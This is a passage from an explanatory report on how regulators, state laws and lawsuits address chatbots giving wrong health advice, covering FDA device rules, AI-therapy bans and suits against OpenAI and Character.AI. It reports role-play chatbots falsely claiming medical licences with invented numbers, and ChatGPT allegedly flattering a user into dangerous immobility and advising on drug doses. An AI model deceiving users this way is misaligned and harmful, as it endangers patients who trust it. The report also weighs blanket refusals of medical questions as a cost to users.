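The administration may have changed the chatbot's instructions, but Lotz also reports innocent explanations from David Nesting, a former federal technology official. The model might answer a question on one attempt and refuse it on the next if the question is near the boundary of what it treats as political. Gemini and Grok might also handle the same question differently, and America.gov may store answers for up to two hours, so some users might receive a stored one. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the restrictions might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

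The White House did not settle the matter, saying only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. On 30 September, the chatbot still contradicted some of Trump's other claims. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. This makes a blanket order to protect the president unlikely, but a narrower instruction about elections is still plausible.

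Unexplained changes will matter more when people can use the site to complete forms and applications, including enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The White House plans a version for early 2027 that will allow this. A wrong answer about who qualifies could then lead directly to a mistaken application.

### Can outsiders tell what has changed?

Asking a reported question again just once reveals little, because answers vary between attempts. A better test would repeat the question many times before and after the supposed correction, along with reworded versions and related questions. In the liver case, testers might ask about the same blood test in a dozen ways, then about kidney and thyroid tests. The operator probably fixed the underlying weakness if the related answers improved too, but only the one answer if the improvement was limited to the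 original wording.

Outsiders can rarely run such a test, because they can't go back to the earlier version. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues audited came in a dated version they could hold fixed. The developers could update some of the others without notice. The audit also cites earlier work showing that a model's recommendations for treating depression can shift even when the model and prompt stay the same. An answer may therefore improve for reasons unrelated to the complaint, and later get worse.

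Consumer products are even harder to test, because the operator can change the hidden instructions or the search step without changing the underlying model. Companies have some reason to keep these details private, since publishing them could help people bypass the safeguards. But they could test reported errors and close variations before and after a correction, and publish the results without revealing how they made the correction.

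An auditor with access to an operator's records can learn more than an outsider. Evidence from the city's technology office allowed New York's comptroller to judge how officials had managed the project as well as how the chatbot performed. But journalists had exposed the chatbot's inaccuracy nearly two years earlier just by asking it questions.

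## What have medical regulators done about chatbot health advice?

Medical regulators have discussed chatbots at length, but none in the United States, the European Union or Britain appears to have penalised a company over bad health advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Their powers cover medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant can therefore stay outside these rules even if millions of people use it to interpret their symptoms.

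### The intended-use test

US law defines medical devices to include products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) briefing for its outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), explains that intended use means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

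The legal test for whether a chatbot is a medical device concerns the company's purpose. A company might sell a chatbot as an assistant for writing, cooking and study, make no claim that it can diagnose anything, and include a notice telling people to see a doctor about medical problems. If a user types in her symptoms and the chatbot suggests three possible illnesses and advises her to rest at home, she has used it for diagnosis, as many people do, but that alone doesn't make the chatbot a medical device. If another company sold the same model as a symptom checker that identifies illnesses, its version would probably need FDA review before going on sale.

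Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if the software is unrelated to disease. The act also excludes some software that helps health professionals make decisions, if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. A chatbot that advises patients can't rely on this second exclusion, because it covers tools for professionals.

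Software that does meet the definition may still avoid review, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk products, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The FDA gives the example of an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping technique for moments of anxiety.

Device status also matters after a product goes on sale, because makers of devices must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The maker of a chatbot that isn't a device doesn't have to, which is one reason nobody knows how many people chatbot health advice has harmed.

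### The advisers' warning about AI therapists

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none for mental health.

The FDA asked the panel about a hypothetical prescription app that would provide automated therapy to adults with major depression who did not want a human therapist. It then changed the case step by step, asking what would happen if people could buy the app without a prescription, if the app also made the diagnosis, or if it treated children.

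Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that the members grew more worried with each change. Some thought the prescription app could help people who were waiting to see a clinician, but several wanted a professional to monitor its use. For the version without a prescription, they wanted randomised trials run independently of the developer, and one member asked for years of safety data on thousands of people. When the discussion turned to children, the chair, Ami Bhatt, told the FDA, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

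John Torous, a psychiatrist on the panel, asked what the FDA would compare such an app with. He suggested a medicine, a walk, or a chatbot conversation about something else. The choice could determine the result, since an app that does better than no treatment may still do worse than a good leaflet. Torous also proposed assuming that each chatbot causes those harms until its maker shows that it doesn't. This is a reasonable standard for a product sold as a treatment for depression, but it would be much harder to apply to one that people also use for homework.

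Unlike the makers of the chatbots people actually use, the imaginary app's maker would openly claim to treat an illness. In a 2025 response to an FDA request for comments, Stanford HAI and its co-signatories pointed out that people widely use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for mental health support, which their makers did not design them for. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. The experts also called for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq.

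The FDA's panel could only advise, so the meeting was a warning. It drew on documented failures. The footnotes to the FDA's briefing cite a PC Mag journalist's test of Grok's therapist persona, which he found terrifying, although the FDA adds that citing a source does not mean endorsing it.

### One narrow clearance

A month later, in December 2025, the FDA cleared a diabetes app made by UpDoc, a small company. The public heard little about it until late June 2026, when UpDoc announced that the app was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". According to the law firm Steptoe, a doctor sets a treatment plan, and the patient talks to the app by voice or text about adjusting their insulin. The language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The FDA put the app in the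 same category as drug dose calculators.

This is a sensible way to limit the damage from hallucination, because the model can't generate the dose itself. But if the model misinterprets a blood sugar reading, the algorithm may correctly calculate a dose from an incorrect number.

Whether UpDoc's app was the first depends on what counts as a generative AI device. After the announcement, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The department may be excluding UpDoc because a fixed algorithm does the app's medical work, but it has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

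The clearance applied existing rules to one company's product, so of the four kinds of official response, it is closest to enforcement. However, it did not penalise anyone or respond to a documented failure.

The FDA has since given other products limited encouragement. In March 2026 it granted breakthrough designation to a RecovryAI app for patients, according to the Congressional Research Service. This designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but doesn't clear the product for market. A separate pilot lets some companies collect data from patients without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports. This resembles the automated therapy that worried the advisory committee, but a supervised pilot could supply some of the evidence its members wanted.

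### Looser guidance in January 2026

In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and on decision-support software. The Congressional Research Service calls the changes "somewhat deregulatory". For example, the wellness guidance lets some wristbands estimate blood pressure without FDA review, as long as the maker presents the reading as wellness information, not as a way to diagnose high blood pressure.

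The FDA's guidance update had a limited direct effect on chatbots, because the decision-support guidance concerns software for professionals and the wellness exclusion still doesn't cover advice about disease. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device. But the update gave companies more reason to describe their products as wellness aids, in the same month that OpenAI launched a chatbot that reads data from wellness apps.

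Guidance isn't binding, but it sets out when the FDA expects to review a product, so in practice this was a rule that required less of companies. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor the law firm Arnold & Porter connects it to any documented chatbot failure in its account.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

So far, the FDA has addressed generative AI most fully in a discussion paper it published on 18 August 2026. The public had until 19 October to answer the paper's 26 questions.

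*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge risk in two ways. The first is how independently the software acts, ranging from only giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. A chatbot's remark that most colds pass within a week would score low on both, while GPT-4o's advice in the Oxford experiment to lie down despite signs of a brain bleed would score higher.

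Some of the FDA's other questions directly concern over-reliance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. The agency also asks about conversations that begin with general information and gradually become more directive, and it recognises that advising too much care can be unsafe, as can advising too little. The Mount Sinai team reported both errors in ChatGPT Health six months earlier, but there is no evidence that its study prompted the question.

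Generative AI devices are difficult to test because people can type almost anything into them. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, quotes the FDA as warning that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA suggests an alternative modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge, safety and communication, then go through some form of "clinical confirmation". This might mean running it on real patients' past questions, letting it work alongside a clinic without affecting care, having it talk to people who play patients, or conducting a full clinical study.

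The FDA says a full study may not always be necessary. That is reasonable for a tool that summarises records for a specialist. But the FDA should require some test with lay users for a chatbot that advises the public, because the models' exam scores did not predict how well the Oxford participants did.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes some sense for software that changes often, and monitoring would pick up questions that no tester had thought of. But patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

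Many health apps run on another company's model, which may change without the app maker's knowledge. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which app makers could then refer to in their applications to the agency.

The paper leaves open which generative AI products are devices. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out this gap and notes that the FDA says "some or all" of the uses now spreading through health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight. A chatbot's advice could therefore rate as highly directive and dangerous on the two scales, but that wouldn't give the FDA authority over it.

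FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, states that the paper is not even draft guidance and doesn't change policy. It also doesn't address whether the FDA would need new powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The paper is therefore a warning rather than an inquiry, since the FDA did not use its powers to require any company to respond. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists hallucination among the risks the FDA identifies, but none of the law firms' summaries mentions a specific failure.

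### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Provider groups want the companies that make generative AI devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Doctors have an interest in this position because they could otherwise have to pay when a device fails. The position is still largely right, because a clinic can't inspect a model's training or control its updates.

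The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, wants the FDA to stay within its present limits. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging software by how independently it acts and by the consequences of error, but opposes extending the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. The Chamber, whose members include developers of the underlying models, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

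The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, supports oversight that is proportionate to risk and leaves room for innovation. In April 2026 it wrote to lawmakers, asking Congress to have the FDA clarify which health AI products are wellness products and which are medical devices, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, a digest of a report by the health news site STAT. The AMA wants to stop companies from avoiding regulation merely by declaring that a product has no medical use. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that regulatory status should be "based on the function of the technology". His concerns also included inadequate responses to crises, according to Medical Economics.

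A test based on function would cover a chatbot that tells people what illness they have, whatever its disclaimer says. It could also cover a search engine that did the same, so Congress would have to decide how personal or directive an answer must be before the rules apply. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, would go further than the AMA. He told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

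Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has enough authority to carry out its own proposals for software that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, so a system of exams and supervised practice for software could overlap with the states' role. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after they go on sale. The order does not cover chatbots in general.

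The FDA has not yet turned the comments into draft guidance, and past experience suggests a long wait. In 2019 it proposed letting makers of AI devices plan certain changes in advance, but it did not publish final guidance on those plans until August 2025. Guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices is on the device centre's list for this fiscal year, but is described there as "under construction".

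The agency also lacks a permanent head. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner when the FDA announced the discussion paper in August. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that some analysts now expect no full-time commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. Michelle Tarver has led the device centre throughout, which may limit the effect of the vacancy, but a decision to regulate the country's most popular chatbots would probably need political support from above her.

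### Is ChatGPT Health already a medical device?

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue that the FDA could act now. Their argument, published by the center as *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, has four premises.

1. A product is a device if even one of its functions is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whatever its other functions are.
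2. The company's own description doesn't settle what it intends. The FDA can also consider the product's design, how the company distributes it and how customers actually use it.
3. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor.
4. If OpenAI has not built in safeguards to stop people using the product for diagnosis, that omission is a deliberate part of its design.

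Martin and Peile conclude that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis, and that the FDA should be obliged to act.

The first two premises are correct statements of current law. The FDA's regulation on intended use even allows the agency to consider a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. The third premise is hard to dispute because so many people tell pollsters they ask chatbots about symptoms.

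The fourth premise is the weakest. A company can leave out a safeguard because it is difficult to build, or because it would also block harmless questions, without wanting people to diagnose themselves. The same reasoning would also make Google's search engine a medical device, since Google knows that people look up their symptoms and doesn't stop them, yet few would call it one. Martin and Peile's argument about the product's use of personal records is better. A website describes an illness the same way to everyone, whereas ChatGPT Health can apply medical knowledge to one person's test results. The FDA could use that feature as evidence of what the product is designed to do, without having to guess why OpenAI left out a safeguard.

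In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as designed to support medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Chamber doesn't mention ChatGPT Health in its comments, but it supports the same position, that software outside the legal definition should stay outside the rules. The FDA has not publicly answered this argument. Its discussion paper doesn't address the question, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview.

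Even if ChatGPT Health is a medical device, the FDA doesn't necessarily have to act. The agency openly declines to enforce the rules for some devices, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review its decisions not to enforce. Martin and Peile's conclusion is therefore stronger as advice to the FDA than as a statement of its legal duty.

Whether it would be good advice depends on how OpenAI responded. OpenAI might submit evidence of safety and start reporting injuries, which would be an improvement. Or it might make the chatbot refuse questions about symptoms, and people without a doctor would lose the good answers along with the bad. The FDA could reduce that risk by requiring reports of serious harm first and full review later.

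Under the present arrangement, a company that disclaims any medical purpose can let its model answer almost any health question without review. UpDoc, which admitted a medical purpose, submitted its app for review and confined its language model to conversation. Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wants to be the first to go through the process.

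### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, relies even more on what the manufacturer says. It defines a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's statements in the labelling, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Under its preamble, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a health care setting. An argument like Martin and Peile's, which depends on how customers behave, would therefore be harder to make in Europe.

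The regulation is stricter once a company does claim a medical purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent certification body before sale. This rule is binding, but the EU adopted it in 2017, before ChatGPT existed, so it wasn't a response to any chatbot failure. The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in devices that need such approval, but not before August 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules, but the changes won't be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

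In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also define intended purpose by the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces them, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device, but that one a developer adapts for medical purposes, or claims is suitable for them, probably is. The MHRA was warning developers, not creating new law or responding to a documented failure. Under its interpretation, ChatGPT Health would be more likely to count as a device than ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built it specifically for health questions.

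The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Its recommendations will bind companies only if the government or the MHRA acts on them. Meanwhile, people in Britain who ask a chatbot instead of contacting the NHS are mostly using products that no medical regulator has checked.

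## What have legislatures, prosecutors and civil courts done about chatbot providers?

US states and private claimants have taken far more action against chatbot companies than medical regulators have. Most of this action concerns children, suicide and delusions, or chatbots that claim to be licensed professionals, and little of it would apply when an ordinary chatbot gives an adult a wrong answer. Private lawsuits over medical advice come closest to covering that situation, but no court appears to have decided yet whether such a claim can succeed.

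### Bans on AI therapists

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* also includes California and Utah among the states that restrict unlicensed mental health services, so the count depends on what qualifies as a ban.

The Illinois law of August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-taking, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Steptoe reports that Rhode Island passed its own ban in June 2026.

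The Illinois law clearly covers an app advertised as an AI therapist. It is less clear whether it covers ChatGPT when someone describes her panic attacks and asks what to do. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as therapy, though some of its replies may resemble therapy. If the law covers only products marketed as therapy, it has the same weakness as the intended-use test for medical devices, and it could push people from apps designed for mental health towards general-purpose chatbots. None of the law firms cited here on these bans mentions a penalty against a chatbot company under them.

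### Implied licences and professional advice

California law reserves certain titles and phrases for licensed health professionals. Since 1 January 2026, section 4999.9 of the state's Business and Professions Code has extended those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the reserved terms in its advertising or replies. The section also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. The state's professional licensing boards enforce these rules.

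A chatbot that introduced itself as a board-certified cardiologist would break this rule, but one that wrongly attributed heart attack symptoms to indigestion would not, unless it also implied that it was licensed.

A New York bill, S7263, would go further. As introduced, it would have made operators liable when a chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed person may give, in law as well as medicine. The state Senate passed an amended version on 26 May 2026, and according to Dechert, a law firm, it then went to the Assembly. The amended bill dropped users' right to sue under it, but would let the state attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the operator.

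The bill rightly gives little weight to disclaimers, but a rule against professional advice would penalise good advice as well as bad. A company facing penalties of $15,000 a day would probably make its chatbot refuse all legal and medical questions.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under an existing law, alleging that the company practised medicine without a licence. The company's Character.AI service lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by other people.

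The facts in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) come from one investigator's conversation with a chatbot. He searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, and the chatbot said yes and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

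Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, not damages. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) points out that the state has no law specifically on AI in health care, so any state with a broadly worded ban on practicing medicine without a license could try the same approach.

Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to Dechert, the company argues that users who know a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument may not help much here, because Pennsylvania's statute lets the state get an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. A harder question for the state is whether a company practises medicine when a user-created character claims to hold a licence when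 asked directly. No ruling appears to have been reported.

In June, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) described a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter picked ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, chose or created a doctor character where possible, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Five of the ten (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked, including "12345" from a Talkie character called "Dr. Jenna".

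The reporter had to push some of the chatbots for a licence number. Replika's character at first declined to give advice and recommended a health care provider. It supplied a number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Kindroid said the model invents a licence number the same way it would invent a case citation. This accurately describes hallucination, but it doesn't help someone who believed the number.

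ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances. Licensing claims are therefore a problem mainly on role-playing sites, while most people with serious questions use general-purpose chatbots. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that in her own study, common language models gave a diagnosis that physicians considered accurate about 76% of the time. If a chatbot gave one of the other diagnoses without claiming credentials, California's rule would not apply, and a case like Pennsylvania's would lack its best evidence.

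### Kentucky, other states and the FTC

Kentucky's attorney general had already sued in January 2026, in what Hogan Lovells calls the first enforcement action against a major provider of companion chatbots. The suit alleges, among other things, that some of the chatbots give minors mental health advice without a professional degree. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) identifies the defendant as Character Technologies and says the case is about exposing minors to harm. Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration makes a narrower claim about its own suit, calling it the first of its kind announced by a governor.

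States have since sued OpenAI as well. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the eight states' accusations echo those in a case over teenagers' use of social media that Meta settled in August. The eight suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are better seen as one coordinated campaign than as eight independent conclusions that OpenAI broke the law. All of these suits are enforcement actions, but their allegations are so far unproven.

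In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes the subject as the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Steptoe still described the orders as outstanding in mid-2026, and no report or enforcement case appears to have come from them. Such inquiries often take years, so the lack of results is not strong evidence that the FTC has lost interest. Even a thorough report on teenagers and companion chatbots would reveal little about adults who ask ChatGPT for medical advice, such as whether to take a second dose.

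### Private lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman in July 2026. His account in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) is unusually detailed because it quotes his conversations with the chatbot. The bromide case lacked such evidence, but Winters's lawyers chose which parts to quote.

Winters alleges that he had been unwell since 2022, with recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. He says doctors largely dismissed his symptoms and he came to rely on ChatGPT-4o for health advice. According to him, the chatbot diagnosed a nervous system disorder and suggested that he stay in a recliner and move little. He says it also suggested that the condition wouldn't count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. One reply read "your current careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying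 your future". On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT had called a tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous", blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. He says his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

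If Winters's account is accurate, this is a clear case of over-reliance on an ordinary chatbot by an adult. Three other suits describe people who allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice about drugs:

- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported in October that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems.
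- In another suit from October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A suit filed in May concerns Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes the allegation that the model regularly "assisted him to choose his next drug".

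Winters's case has joined a larger group in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February the court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, mostly alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. The lawyers discussed eight of these in their motion for coordination. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five were over deaths, and only two involved minors. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge to save time and is not a ruling on their merits.

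Claimants elsewhere have won early rulings. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's suit over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reports that the judge rejected Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment's free speech protection shielded its chatbots. OpenAI also failed to end a suit by a family who blame ChatGPT for a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. At this stage judges generally assume that the claimants' account is true and ask whether the law would then allow a claim, so neither ruling is a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff, but a settlement doesn't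 establish fault either.

In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice, the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon, then tried to reopen it without a lawyer. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that Nippon alleges ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" her wish to challenge the settlement and helped her file 21 motions. The suit, in federal court in Illinois, is for unlicensed practice of law, abuse of process and interference with a contract, according to National Law Review. Nippon wants compensation for its own costs, so a win would not help Dela Torre if bad advice led her to give up a fair settlement.

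### What a claimant must prove

Under California law, Winters can try to show that ChatGPT-4o was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. He blames its flattering manner, its memory of earlier chats and its failure to end conversations about medical emergencies. He argues that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI already cut off some requests involving copyright.

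Winters may have trouble showing that a wrong answer is a defect at all. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas and information in the book. The judge in Garcia's case drew a similar line, allowing product claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas or expressions within it. This explains why Winters's lawyers emphasise memory and flattery as much as the bad advice. Winters has a better argument than the mushroom pickers, though, because ChatGPT wrote its advice for him, while the publisher printed the same text for everyone.

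Winters's second claim is that OpenAI failed to warn him. ChatGPT carried a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Winters calls this notice inadequate, and experiments offer little evidence that such notices help people catch errors. But those results could also weaken his case, because he must show that a better warning would have changed what he did.

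To prove causation, Winters must show that the advice was a substantial factor in keeping him in the recliner and away from a doctor, and that staying there without care was a substantial factor in his injury. His conversations should help with the first part. They allegedly show him asking, hours before the emergency, whether he should go to hospital, which suggests that he hadn't yet decided. The second part may be harder to prove, because clots have many causes and he was already ill.

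OpenAI can also point to Winters's own choices. In October 2024 the chatbot told him to consult a health care provider about numbness in his thigh, and he alleges that relatives urged him to get care. California juries can divide the blame, so if a jury put his losses at $1 million and found him 40% responsible, he would receive $600,000. His lawyers argue that the product's design impaired his judgement and that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. If the jury agreed, it would probably assign him a smaller share of the blame.

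Winters also claims that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. In California, breaking a law meant to protect people like the claimant can create a presumption of negligence, which the defendant must then rebut. His lawyers rely on the state's general ban on unlicensed medicine and on section 4999.9. Section 4999.9 is a weak basis because it took effect almost six months after his embolism, and new laws don't normally apply to earlier conduct.

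According to ArentFox Schiff, his demands besides money include hard-coded refusals to diagnose or treat, the destruction of GPT-4o, and a pause in ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. An audit would be a proportionate response to the faults that the Mount Sinai team reported, but blanket refusals would block good advice as well as bad.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

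Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some US states impose similar duties on providers of companion chatbots. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March 2026 that would require frequent reminders and referrals to crisis services, but White reported in June that a House committee had not voted on it.

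This duty protects people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, as a customer might on a company's help page. People who open ChatGPT to ask about a rash already know it is a chatbot. Knowing this may not make them more careful, since source labels hardly changed people's judgements in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. The duty also applies whether or not the answer is correct.

The EU's new rules on product liability may matter more. From 9 December 2026, member states must treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for injuries from a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. But the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. No court has yet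 had to decide under the new rules whether a chatbot's wrong answer counts as information or as a defect in the software.

### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants a single national standard in place of state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Downard (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations*, found that state lawmakers were still pressing ahead with regulation in May. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override. Ruder's list of seven bans dates from November 2026.

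If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could leave the actions about children in place, because the president's order said that his proposal to Congress should not displace state laws on child safety. Bans on AI therapy for adults would be more likely to be overridden. Pennsylvania's case might survive because it relies on a general law against unlicensed medicine, not a law about AI, but that would depend on how Congress worded the override. Hogan Lovells also mentions a pending federal bill on chatbots that appear to provide any type of professional service, so Congress could also add duties.

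### An ordinary wrong answer to an adult

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot that did not claim to be licensed told an adult with a real brain bleed to lie down in a dark room, the same advice one Oxford participant received.

| Measure | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| State bans on AI therapy | No, because the question is not about mental health |
| California's rule on implied licences | No, because the chatbot implied no licence |
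| State laws against unlicensed medicine | Possibly, if a court held that the reply amounted to practising medicine |
| New York's bill, as introduced | Probably, if it became law |
| Kentucky's suit and the FTC's orders | No, because they concern minors |
| The EU's disclosure duty | No, because the user knows it is a chatbot |
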